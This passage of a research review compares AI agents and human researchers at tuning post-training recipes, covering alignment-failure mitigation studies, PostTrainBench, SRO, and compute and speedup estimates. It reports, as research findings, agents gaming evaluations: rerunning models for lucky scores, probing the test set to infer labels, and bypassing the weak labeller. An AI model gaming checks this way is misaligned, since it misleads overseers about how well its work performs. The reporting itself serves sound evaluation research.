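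Turning off early stopping left the score about the same, at 82.8, but made the search less than a third as efficient. Over the four tasks, LLMZero stopped 62% of its runs early. Fang and colleagues estimate that this saved 40% to 60% of the GPU time.

In the schedules LLMZero found, the maximum answer length and the number of answers per prompt only increased, while the learning rate and temperature moved up and down. β changed at 12 of the 13 transitions. A schedule copied from the music task, with no further search, scored 41.3 on chemistry and 58.3 on general science, about as well as LLMZero's own schedules for those tasks. On biomedical questions it scored 36.2, worse than the practitioner's fixed settings. All the tasks used the same model and the same number of training examples, so copying probably worked better than it usually would.

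The quality of the language model matters more for LLMZero than it did for Centaur. In a smaller experiment on Qwen3 0.6B, LLMZero scored 61.5% with Claude Opus 4.8, 55.5% with Sonnet 4.6 and 39.5% with Haiku 4.5. Ordinary training with default settings scored 44.0%, so searching with Haiku 4.5 was worse than not searching.

A general-purpose agent in the same study, Claude Opus 4.6 with instructions for running training jobs, used 488 to 709 GPU-hours per task, while random search used 4,500 to 6,800. The agent could stop and resume runs but had no tree search. It scored 37.0 on chemistry, 40.2 on biomedical questions, 80.0 on music and 56.6 on general science, beating both random and grid search on every task except chemistry.

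That is 6 to 11 times less GPU time, but random search was a weak baseline because it trained all eight configurations to the end. On biomedical questions, one run took 1,741 GPU-hours, while the run that produced the best model took 171. A person watching the training curves would have stopped many of the other runs early. The agent also cost $635 to $1,146 per task in language-model fees, compared with $8 to $15 for LLMZero, which used 4,159 to 10,013 GPU-hours.

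### Seeds, safety scores and larger models

The DPO grid used only one training seed per configuration, but adding seeds for at least the best few configurations would take fairly little compute. A run at 4 billion parameters took about 100 GPU-hours, so training the top three configurations with four new seeds each would take about 1,200 GPU-hours, or 14% of the training time already used. The 25 seeds in the simulations measure only variation from the search, since every simulated search used the same 70 training runs.

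The grid also lacks safety scores, and adding them would take more compute. Mahadik and colleagues released their scores and training compute figures but not the trained models, so other researchers would have to retrain the models to test their safety. Training took 6,723 GPU-hours for the Qwen3 grid on Dolci.

The largest model in the grid has 14 billion parameters. Extrapolating beyond that is risky, because the best settings for 1.7 billion parameters were nearly the worst for 4 billion. It would also be most useful to test partial runs on larger models. If early rankings there are as reliable as they were at 4 billion parameters, a team could safely finish one candidate in sixteen. If their reliability keeps declining as it did between 4 and 14 billion, the team would have to train more candidates for longer, and much of the factor of 2.9 would disappear.

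## Automated recipe search compared with human researchers

Language-model agents that write their own training code can change the whole recipe, just as people can, and several projects from 2026 compared agents with people. Searching a fixed set of hyperparameters brings only small gains, and the agents did much better against people than those gains would suggest. But in most of these comparisons, the people had less time, fewer attempts or a different goal. Many of the recipes also use supervised fine-tuning instead of preference tuning.

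### Five agents on each of ten failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of agents try to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models (2 to 7 billion parameters). They did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models the agents ran on. The ten failures were deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each failure, the researchers picked the model with the most room to improve.

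Four agents first survey the literature on the failure. Five more, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent reads the survey and the other agents' results, chooses a method and writes it up before seeing its score. A monitoring model checks the code, the agent trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores the result on three to five safety benchmarks. The agents can use almost any objective and any data except benchmark data and text from a larger model, so they can't just copy a better-behaved model.

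For each benchmark, the program calculates how much of the possible improvement the method achieved:

share closed = (score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 26%. If it closed none of the gap on the third, it would score zero. The program also disqualifies a method that clearly damages general knowledge, arithmetic or the ability to follow format instructions.

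The agents proposed 1,601 methods across the ten failures. Of these, 56% relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning and 28% on DPO or a related preference objective. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation. Few agents tried reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into 30 minutes. Scores rose on all ten failures, and on average they reached about four fifths of their final value in the first quarter of a run.

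### Ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and ran the training with three random seeds.

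The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents first overtook that idea after 6.4 hours on average. On three failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. Overtaking the best human idea took an average of 8.6 hours on the other four, which implies an average of about 3.5 hours on the three where it was easier to beat.

The agents were also cheap. Model fees were about $4 per agent-hour, so running five agents for the full 48 hours costs about $960, not counting GPUs. Eight hours of one researcher's work cost up to $1,200.

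The most serious weakness of the comparison is that the researchers never saw a score. They submitted a plan, and nobody revised it after the first test. This is a large disadvantage because a plan scores zero if it fails to improve even one benchmark. An agent whose plan scored zero would see which benchmark had failed and try again. For this reason, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

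For deception, for example, the best human idea and the agents' best method both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure, using its own honest answers as targets. They differ in how they build the control examples and in settings such as the learning rate, which is about 1 × 10⁻⁴ in the human plan and 5 × 10⁻⁵ in the agents'. The human plan lists its settings as starting values to tune, but the researcher had no chance to tune them.

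The agents also benefit more from luck. Their result for each failure is the best of about 150 noisy scores, while the human result is the best of about four. If all the methods were equally good and the noise were normally distributed, the best of 150 would be expected to score 2.65 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only 1.03. Using three seeds for each human idea further reduces the effect of luck on its score. Some agents tried to exploit the noise. Chen and colleagues caught 39 methods that involved cheating, and in 26 of these the agent reran the same model in the hope of a better score. One of these reruns reached the top three for its failure, but none won.

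The capability check is also lenient, because it disqualifies a method only if the 95% intervals before and after training don't overlap. With 200 prompts and a score near 70%, each interval extends 6 or 7 points either way, so the check can miss a drop of up to about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points. The score for following format instructions fell with all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12.0 points in five cases. No single drop was large enough to fail the check, but a drop in all ten is unlikely to be due to chance.

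A further experiment suggests that the researchers' ideas were better than their scores indicated. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas, one idea per run, and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The agents had to implement the human idea faithfully first, but could then tune, modify or eventually abandon it. Both groups ended up with about the same scores. The human ideas were therefore no worse as starting points than the agents' own, and repeated testing probably accounts for much of the agents' lead. However, starting from an expert's idea didn't measurably help the agents either.

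### People who could run experiments

In another Anthropic project, from April 2026, the people could run experiments and see the results. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (trained strong model − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

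The main task was to predict which of two chat answers people prefer, much as a reward model does. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

That is a very large difference, and the human baseline is strong for the methods it covers. But the researchers were tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents also worked longer. If both researchers worked eight hours a day for the whole week, they spent 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total.

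The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so the test set effectively became a validation set. Some trained with many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best. Others worked out correct labels by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score rose. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, although these tricks alone are unlikely to explain the whole gap from 0.23. On the mathematics and coding tasks, agents found ways to get the labels without using the weak model at all, so Wen and colleagues used those tasks only to test finished ideas.

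The nine agents progressed faster and reached a higher final score when people gave each one a different broad research direction than when the agents chose their own, because unguided agents soon crowded into a few approaches such as self-training. Chen and colleagues later found no such benefit with a newer model. They gave jailbreak teams no human idea, one shared idea or five different ideas, with seven runs each. The five ideas made the early search more varied, but the variety disappeared within about 20 methods and the final scores were no higher. The difference between the two projects could come from the newer model, the task or the number of runs.

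*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) makes a comparison that is closer to ordinary tuning. A3 is an agent system, also from Anthropic's fellowship programme, that starts from one example of bad behaviour and generates similar harmful prompts, along with harmless prompts that resemble them. A second agent then runs supervised fine-tuning 30 times, adjusting the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, the adapter size and the weight of each kind of data after each run. The aim is to bring the model's failure rate below 5%, with a loss of no more than one point on capability tests and as few refusals of harmless prompts as possible.

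Zhang and colleagues tuned one set of hyperparameters by hand for the human baseline and used it with five different ratios of harmful to harmless prompts. A3 gave better trade-offs than this baseline on sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak. On a published sycophancy test, it lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's failure rate from 68% to 42%, while the score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general knowledge test, hardly changed. But the agent could adapt both the data and the settings over 30 runs, while the baseline drew its prompts at random from the different categories. A person given 30 runs to adjust the mixture might have closed much of the gap.

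In the same project, Zhang and colleagues used the hand-tuned Qwen settings on Llama 3.1 8B, and its MMLU-Pro score fell from 46% to 12%, close to the score from guessing. They take this as evidence of the need for an automated agent. The result does show that the settings needed retuning, but anyone who ran a capability test would have noticed the problem at once. Because nobody had retuned the settings for Llama, the 34-point loss doesn't measure how much an agent would improve on a person who had. A3 itself did only modestly on Llama, lowering the sycophancy rate by little more than two points while devoting 85% of the training data to preserving general abilities.

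### Whether the gains carry over

An agent that tries 150 methods on the same benchmarks may overfit to them. Chen and colleagues checked for this with a benchmark the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on it for all ten failures. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results rule out luck as the full explanation for the improvements, but they compare the agents' methods with no training, not with the researchers' ideas.

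Another test used Petri, an automated audit in which one model talks to the target for several turns and tries to provoke the bad behaviour. A judge model scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10, with lower scores being safer. For two failures, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on the leaderboard:

| Failure | Untrained | 1st percentile | 10th percentile | Near the median | Winner |
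| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deception | 7.5 | 8.1 | 7.0 | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Prompt injection | 8.7 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

A middling method achieved nearly all of the winner's improvement. It gained 6.2 points on prompt injection, compared with the winner's 6.6, and matched the winner on deception. Four methods per failure are too few to establish exactly how improvement relates to leaderboard performance, but an agent's lead at the top of the leaderboard may mean a much smaller advantage outside it.

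The number of benchmarks a team can see matters a great deal. When one team could see only a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others. Three larger teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods also generalized poorly, with an average change on unseen tests within 0.03 of zero.

The agents could also improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each run used twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece for a week, or about 16,000 GPU-hours, nearly twice the training time in Mahadik and colleagues' DPO experiments. The average audit score fell from 6.2 to 4.9 for the smaller model and from 6.5 to 4.3 for the larger. Both searches levelled off, and on the larger model the last 112 submissions, made over 80 hours, produced nothing better. The program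 rejected many submissions that scored much higher on safety because their models refused too many harmless requests.

The weak-to-strong methods transferred less reliably. Wen and colleagues took two ideas that agents had found on the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, retuning the hyperparameters without changing the methods. The best idea worked on both. The other relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, and it worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where those guesses were much worse.

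Wen and colleagues also tested one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It estimates how often the weak labels are wrong, combines them with the strong model's own judgements and retrains on the corrected labels. The method had a PGR of 0.78 in the original experiment, but in production it improved the score by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they measured the strong model's judgements too crudely by using only the probabilities of the single tokens A and B. Even if they are right, the extra human work needed to make the method succeed would reduce the effort saved by automating the search.

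### Against the developers' own models

Official chat models are a much stronger human standard, since teams of specialists spend thousands of GPU-hours on them. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a base model, one target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 GPU. The agent must find its own data and write its own training code. The full test covers seven benchmarks and four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. A judge model checks for cheating, such as training on test questions or submitting someone else's chat model, and any run that fails gets the base model's score.

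In the March 2026 results, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with a weighted average of 23.2%, against 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official ones. These are its scores on each benchmark, averaged over the four models:

| Benchmark | Base model | Agent | Official model | Share of the gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 75.9 | 85.0 | 89% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 25.5 | 36.2 | 61% |
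| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 41.0 | 87.0 | 31% |
| Health advice (HealthBench) | 9.5 | 18.8 | 43.3 | 28% |
| Coding (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 24.7 | 71.5 | 20% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 1.7 | 5.0 | 29.2 | 12% |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 1.3 | 7.8 | 70.2 | 9% |

Because of how Rank and colleagues weight their average, the agent's overall share of the gap, 36%, is the plain average of the last column. Some of this improvement comes only from better formatting. GPQA has four options, so 25.5% is about what guessing would give, and the base models scored lower because they often failed to answer in the required form. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt, without training, raised the base models' average to 18.1%. Creative writing is probably the closest of the seven to ordinary preference tuning, and the agent made the least progress on it.

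The version of *PostTrainBench* for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent, which closes 47% of the gap if the base scores are unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, had scored 9.9%. Results are therefore improving quickly, and the strongest agents now available would probably do better.

Models trained by agents have already beaten the developers' official versions on a few narrow targets. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma 3 4B to 89% on function calling, against 67% for Google's own version. Another agent-trained model reached 91% on the same benchmark, against 84% for the official SmolLM3. These comparisons favour the agents, which could optimise for one benchmark and ignore everything else, while the developers wanted a good general assistant. The developers also had far more computing power, so the overall gap between agents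 and developers would be smaller with equal resources.

More structure can help agents make better use of a small budget. Liu, Tang and colleagues (October 2026) describe a system called SRO in *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*. An agent first researches the task and lists usable datasets, ways to generate more data, mixtures and training settings. A language model then proposes recipes from this list, and a statistical model trained on earlier results picks the next one to run.

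With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent and ten hours per benchmark, SRO raised Qwen3 4B's average score on three benchmarks from 30.6 to 66.8, closing 88% of the gap to the official model's 71.9. When it had 20 hours to produce a single model for six benchmarks, SRO closed 69% of the gap. Liu and colleagues present the official models as reference points, not competitors. SRO's scores are probably a little too high because it chose its final model using half of the test questions, or 50 of them for health advice.

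Chen and colleagues made a more demanding comparison, against Anthropic's own alignment training. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The checkpoint had already had some supervised training on alignment data, but not most of the later stages. The agent could change only the training data and had to reduce all ten failures together. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours, and the checkpoint trained on the best one had an alignment score of 65% on Petri. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

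Getting that close with about 2,400 examples is impressive. But the agent selected recipes by their scores on this audit, while Anthropic's training had to produce a model that was also good at many other things. The agent's result is also the best of more than 50 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would survive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers normally do after alignment training or mix with it.

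### Better settings or a wider space

The agents could have improved their results by finding better hyperparameters for familiar recipes or by changing the recipes. For sycophancy, Chen and colleagues partly separated these possibilities by restricting only what the agents could do with the objective and the data. The agents could still tune settings such as the learning rate.

| What the agents could use | Overall score | Gap closed on feedback | Gap closed on personal disputes |
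| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any method | 26.4% | 67.7% | 33.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning with a KL term, free choice of data | 18.7% | 61.9% | 12.9% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, unaltered public data | 6.0% | 41.0% | 1.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, free choice of data | 4.5% | 37.0% | 1.1% |

The KL term trains the model to match the token probabilities of a copy of itself, which acts as a teacher. When any method was allowed, the winning agent also altered the copy's internal activations to make it less sycophantic before using it as the teacher.

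Letting agents choose the data didn't help at all while the objective stayed the same. Changing the objective raised the score from 4.5% to 18.7%, about two thirds of the way to the unrestricted result. Chen and colleagues conclude that the objective matters more than the data here, but the evidence is one run of each kind, on one failure in one model. The score is also a geometric mean, which exaggerates the contrast. If the third benchmark's results are calculated from the other figures, the plain average of the three is about 36% for agents that could use any method and 13% for agents that could choose their data but had to use supervised fine-tuning. By that measure, the unrestricted agents scored less than three times as high, instead of almost six times.

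Data can still matter more in other cases. For the Opus 4.8 checkpoint, the agent improved the model by changing only the data. Ivison and colleagues' DPO experiments also suggest this, since the choice of dataset could lower safety by more than 30 points. The most important part of the recipe is probably the one limiting the model's performance.

Liu and colleagues ran a search over training settings alone, using 5,000 fixed examples from GSM8K's training set. It brought Qwen3 1.7B to 55.7% on GSM8K and Qwen3 4B to 74.8%. SRO, which could also choose and generate data, reached 68.2% and 87.6%, which is 12 to 13 points higher. However, the narrow search was weak because it had only eight configurations for supervised fine-tuning and tried six of them. The best one used the highest learning rate and the most passes available, so better settings could well have been just outside the grid.

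One SRO run gives a rough idea of how much data, algorithm and training settings each contribute. The first recipe for Qwen3 1.7B scored 52.4% on HumanEval. Newly generated data raised this to 62.2%, switching to GRPO raised it to 64.0%, and adjusting the training settings raised it to 64.6%. The last gain amounts to one more problem solved out of 164. The settings might have looked more important if SRO had tuned them first, but they seem unlikely to account for most of the 12-point gain.

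The search method also mattered less than having a good list of recipes to search. When Liu and colleagues replaced the language model's proposals with random recipes from the same list, but kept the statistical model that picks among them, the six-benchmark average fell by 1.3 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. Without the list, it fell by 10.8 and 13.5 points. Removing the list also removed the ready-made code for running recipes, so some of this loss may come from agents spending their time on programming.

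Architecture accounts for 94% of the variance in Li's 10,469 dashcam experiments, but a single bad option can produce such a split, so the result is not necessarily stronger evidence for the same conclusion. If half the runs use an architecture averaging 0.556, half use one averaging 0.92, and settings cause a standard deviation of 0.046 within each, architecture accounts for 94% of the variance. Without the bad architecture, settings account for all of it, although they matter no more than before.

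Another reason not to apply the 94% to preference tuning is that an existing language model's architecture is already fixed, which removes the largest source of variation in Li's experiments. Data and objectives might also cause variation, but nobody has shown that they cause as much. Mahadik and colleagues also got a wide spread of DPO results by changing only numerical settings.

The larger gains seem to come from searching a wider space of recipes, which raises the best achievable result, f*. The evidence is reasonably consistent across sycophancy, mathematics and coding, although most of it comes from supervised fine-tuning or self-distillation. No published experiment has compared agents with skilled people on the same preference-tuning problem and with the same number of runs, first with a fixed recipe and then with one they could change.

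People can search a wider space too, so the extra width doesn't favour agents by itself. The runs that began with human ideas did as well as the others, which suggests that the agents' advantage came from testing and revising about 150 methods in two days. A researcher who could delegate that testing might do just as well. If so, the agents mainly contribute many quick attempts, and their lead should shrink when each attempt takes days instead of half an hour.

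Hyperparameters still matter in a wide search because a good idea can fail with a bad learning rate. Wen and colleagues give the example of a method whose gradients explode. A search program that uses only the final score might drop the method, whereas an agent that reads the training logs can correct the settings and run it again. Some gains that appear to come from new methods may therefore depend on ordinary tuning.

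## An estimate of the possible speedup

There seems to be no published estimate of how much automated search could add to preference tuning by skilled people, so the figures below are a new calculation. They rest mostly on Mahadik and colleagues' DPO experiments and on assumptions that readers can replace. The calculation covers, in order, the gain in score that people miss when tuning by hand, the compute a search could save, and tuning's share of a whole project.

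### Score left after human tuning

At 4 billion parameters, the Elo ratings of 16 configurations spanned 295 points. Suppose that a person picks k of the 16 at random, trains them and keeps the best. The average shortfall from the best of all 16 depends on how the ratings are distributed between the two extremes. If they follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation σ is about 84 points. With E(n) again standing for the expected best of n trials,

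shortfall = σ · [E(16) − E(k)]

If the ratings are evenly spaced, neighbours are 295/15 points apart, and

shortfall = (295/15) · (16 − k)/(k + 1)

Most of the spread may instead come from a few very bad configurations. In the last column of the table, twelve configurations are evenly spaced within 80 points of the best, and the other four are evenly spaced over the remaining 215 points. The percentages show how often the best of the 16 would beat the person's choice.

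| Configurations tried | Normal ratings | Evenly spaced ratings | A few very bad ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (inherited default) | 148 (70%) | 148 (70%) | 84 (62%) |
| 4 | 62 (59%) | 47 (57%) | 17 (53%) |
| 6 | 42 (56%) | 28 (54%) | 10 (51%) |
| 8 | 29 (54%) | 17 (53%) | 6 (51%) |
| All 16 | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) | 0 (50%) |

The first few trials achieve most of the possible improvement. The shortfall after four trials differs by a factor of 3.5 across the columns, even though the spread is the same in each.

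Treating an inherited default as one random draw is a crude approximation. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the settings that were best at 8 billion parameters had a regret of 0.028, while those that were best at 1.7 billion had a regret of 0.997. If Elo ratings followed the same pattern, the default from the 8-billion model would fall about 8 points short of the best settings, and the default from the 1.7-billion model about 294 points short. So 148 points is a reasonable average over many teams, but it poorly predicts the shortfall for any one team.

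People who tune hyperparameters don't pick values at random either. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports trying five DPO learning rates for one open model, all between 8 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and 2 × 10⁻⁶ did best. Such a narrow range makes sense only for people who already know roughly where to look, and they should do better than five random draws. It also found that its models needed much higher learning rates than an earlier recipe for Llama 3.1 had used, so reusing the earlier rates would have worked badly.

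Two weaknesses of the grid bias the estimate in opposite directions. Each configuration had only one training seed, and the Elo test adds noise because it samples both the model's answers and the judge's verdicts. With 500 prompts per opponent, sampling error against a single opponent would be roughly 15 points. If the total noise has a standard deviation of 20 points and the ratings are normal, about 6% of every difference in the first column is luck, and the 148 points shrink to 139. Because of noise, someone who runs the whole grid will also sometimes keep the wrong configuration. This lowers the rating by 4 points on average, which repeated runs could recover.

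The best β was at the edge of the grid, and the learning rate with the best average on the chat benchmarks was below the range of these 16 configurations, so extending the grid would probably find a better configuration. If the extension were equivalent to 16 more draws from the same distribution, the expected best rating would rise by about 25 points if ratings are normally distributed and 10 if they are evenly spread. A team that has already tried every configuration in the grid would therefore probably gain more from extending it than from reducing the noise.

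### Compute, and the ceiling that evaluation sets

Stopping weak runs early reduces training compute but not evaluation compute. If training had used no compute in Mahadik and colleagues' experiments and evaluation had stayed the same, total compute would have fallen by a factor of only 3.5. The next table gives this upper limit for each Qwen3 model on the main dataset, along with the reduction in total compute if training compute falls by a factor of 2.9, which partial runs make possible.

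| Parameters | Training, GPU-hours | Evaluation, GPU-hours | Saving with partial runs | Saving with free training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 234 | 410 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 315 | 356 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| 4 billion | 1,787 | 723 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| 8 billion | 1,578 | 500 | 2.0 | 4.2 |
| 14 billion | 2,809 | 614 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| All experiments | 8,454 | 3,395 | 1.9 | 3.5 |

The last row includes the Llama and UltraFeedback runs. Its 1.9 becomes 1.8 if the search scores its finalist twice, once after the partial run and once at the end. The possible speedup is also limited when runs are short. On UltraFeedback, where a run has less than a quarter as many steps, removing training from the total entirely would have reduced it by a factor of only 2.1. These totals leave out supervised fine-tuning and crashed jobs, which would add to the total in a real project.

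If a search scored each candidate once instead of at about eleven checkpoints, the ceiling on the speedup could rise from 3.5 to about 28. But a small test can only separate candidates that differ a lot in quality. Detecting a lead of 10 Elo points with 95% confidence takes about 4,600 comparisons, and AlpacaEval has only 805 prompts. A search could sensibly use a small test to discard bad configurations and a much larger one to choose among the last few, though the larger test would use some of the saved compute.

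The simulated searches suggest that a 2.9-fold speedup in training is optimistic. After equal training time, BOHB finished at best 0.10 standard deviations above random search. If scores are normally distributed, random search would need about 20 full runs instead of 16 to gain that much, so BOHB was about 1.25 times as fast. If the compute for evaluation stays the same, total compute falls by a factor of 1.2. The 2.9 figure assumes that a team finishes only the run that leads after 30% of training, and that this run is as good as the winner of a full search.

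Reasonable low, middle and high values for the saving on tuning are therefore 1.2, 1.9 and 3.5. The high value is an upper limit for this evaluation method, and no actual search has reached it.

### The share of a project that tuning takes

Amdahl's law turns a saving on tuning into a saving on the whole project:

| Tuning's share of the project | Tuning 1.2 times faster | 1.9 times faster | 3.5 times faster | Instantaneous |
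| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.02 | 1.05 | 1.08 | 1.11 |
| 30% | 1.05 | 1.17 | 1.27 | 1.43 |
| 50% | 1.09 | 1.31 | 1.56 | 2.00 |

The share matters at least as much as the quality of the search. A perfect search saves less when the share is 10% than a modest search saves when the share is 30%.

There is little published evidence on the share. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring it, reporting how long each stage took for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The whole process took about 56 days, including about nine for post-training. The supervised fine-tuning sweep ran for 36 hours, with another 12 for evaluating and merging models. The DPO learning-rate sweep took about 18 hours, and reinforcement learning about five days.

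The DPO sweep took 8% of post-training time and a little over 1% of the total. Adding the fine-tuning sweep brings the share of post-training to 31%. Both figures probably overstate how many days a search could save, because a sweep also produces the model that the team keeps. When run in parallel, a sweep of five learning rates takes hardly longer than one run but uses five times the GPUs, so tuning's share of compute is larger than its share of time. Ettinger and colleagues say that their timeline mostly reflects applying their best recipe and leaves out substantial changes or new research ideas. Including the months of experiments that produced the recipe would lower tuning's share if they went into new data and methods, and raise it if they went into more sweeps.

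The evidence on staff time, as distinct from machine time, is only descriptive. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research group Epoch AI. All eight said that engineering and debugging can take a great deal of time, while planning seemed to take little time but mattered a lot. Only two, both involved in large-scale training, described running experiments as a substantial job. One of them kept a spreadsheet of training jobs and worked through the scheduler's documentation to submit them. Tuning wasn't a separate category in these accounts, and would be split among running experiments, monitoring them and analysing results. Owen suggests measuring how long researchers spend on each task as a natural next step.

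That step was still missing two years later. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks in AI research and rates how far current AI systems automate each one, but it gives no hours. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that final training runs are a small share of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. Experiments of some kind must take up much of the rest, but the analysis doesn't separate learning-rate sweeps from tests of new architectures. There is too little evidence to narrow the range of 10% to 50%.

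### Low, middle and high cases

The last table combines the three steps for teams that differ only in how much they have already tuned. A team using an inherited default trains one configuration, a team that has tuned moderately trains six, and a team that has tuned well trains all 16.

| Baseline | Elo gain: low | Middle | High | Project speedup: low | Middle | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
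| Inherited default | 8 (51%) | 158 (71%) | 319 (86%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Moderately tuned | 10 (51%) | 38 (55%) | 67 (60%) | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.24 |
| Well tuned | 0 (50%) | 14 (52%) | 29 (54%) | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.56 |

For the moderately tuned team, the low gain assumes a few very bad configurations, the middle gain assumes evenly spaced ratings, and the high gain assumes normally distributed ratings. For the inherited default, the low and high gains are based on the two measured transfers, since a single default can perform almost anywhere from badly to well. Extending the grid adds 10 points to every middle gain and 25 to every high gain. The well-tuned team's middle and high gains also include the 4 points lost to noise.

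In the speedup estimates, the well-tuned team spends 10%, 30% or 50% of its project on tuning, and search makes tuning 1.2, 1.9 or 3.5 times faster. The moderately tuned team does 6/16 as much tuning and the same amount of other work, so tuning takes up 4%, 14% or 27% of its project.

A team can't get the full speedup and the full gain in score together, because the full speedup requires stopping the search once it matches the score people reached, before it can improve on that score. A team using an inherited default has the most to gain in score but no tuning time to save. Adding a search would make its project about a fifth longer in the middle case, and the new model would win 71% of comparisons with the old one. A team that already tunes well would gain little in score but would finish sooner.

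The middle case for the well-tuned team is the most relevant to whether automated tuning can beat skilled people. In that case, the model wins 52% of comparisons, or the project takes 14% less time. All the figures assume that the search finds the best available configuration, so an actual program should do slightly worse. The low and high columns also assume that every uncertain quantity errs in the same direction, which isn't very likely.

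### A comparison with pretraining optimisers

Research on pretraining offers a check, because researchers there have measured how much of a claimed speedup remains when the baseline is properly tuned. An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Many papers have claimed that a new optimiser trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, which has been the standard for years.

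Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimiser they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated the process until nothing helped. They then fitted a curve to AdamW's results,

loss(D) = a · D^(−b) + c

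where D is the number of training tokens and a, b and c are constants. Solving it for another optimiser's loss gives the number of tokens AdamW would need to match that loss, and the ratio of the two token counts is the speedup.

Against this baseline, no alternative was more than 1.4 times as fast, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best were only 1.1 times as fast. At that size, their lower loss no longer improved scores on other tests, which averaged 67.15 for AdamW and 66.98 for Muon, one of the strongest alternatives. Earlier comparisons had used weak baselines. In a widely copied recipe for a model with 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which matched the speedup claimed for most of the new optimisers. The earlier claim that held up best was a speedup of 1.4 times for an optimiser called Soap, from one of the few papers that had tuned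 its baseline separately.

*Tune the Baseline First* (Xin, 2026) measured the same effect for one change to Muon that weakens its weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) as the learning rate falls. When both versions used the same setting, the change cut compute by a factor of 1.52. After Xin tuned both, the factor was 1.03. The remaining advantage was probably real, since it appeared with all four random seeds.

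Other comparisons mostly agree. According to *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026), no other optimizer beat a carefully tuned AdamW on two of four tasks, and others beat it by tiny margins on the third and substantial margins on the fourth. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) reports results from AlgoPerf, a benchmark that times training algorithms on a range of tasks. In the part that doesn't allow tuning for each task, hyperparameters still accounted for much of the difference in practical performance, and the best learning-rate ranges for different tasks often didn't overlap.

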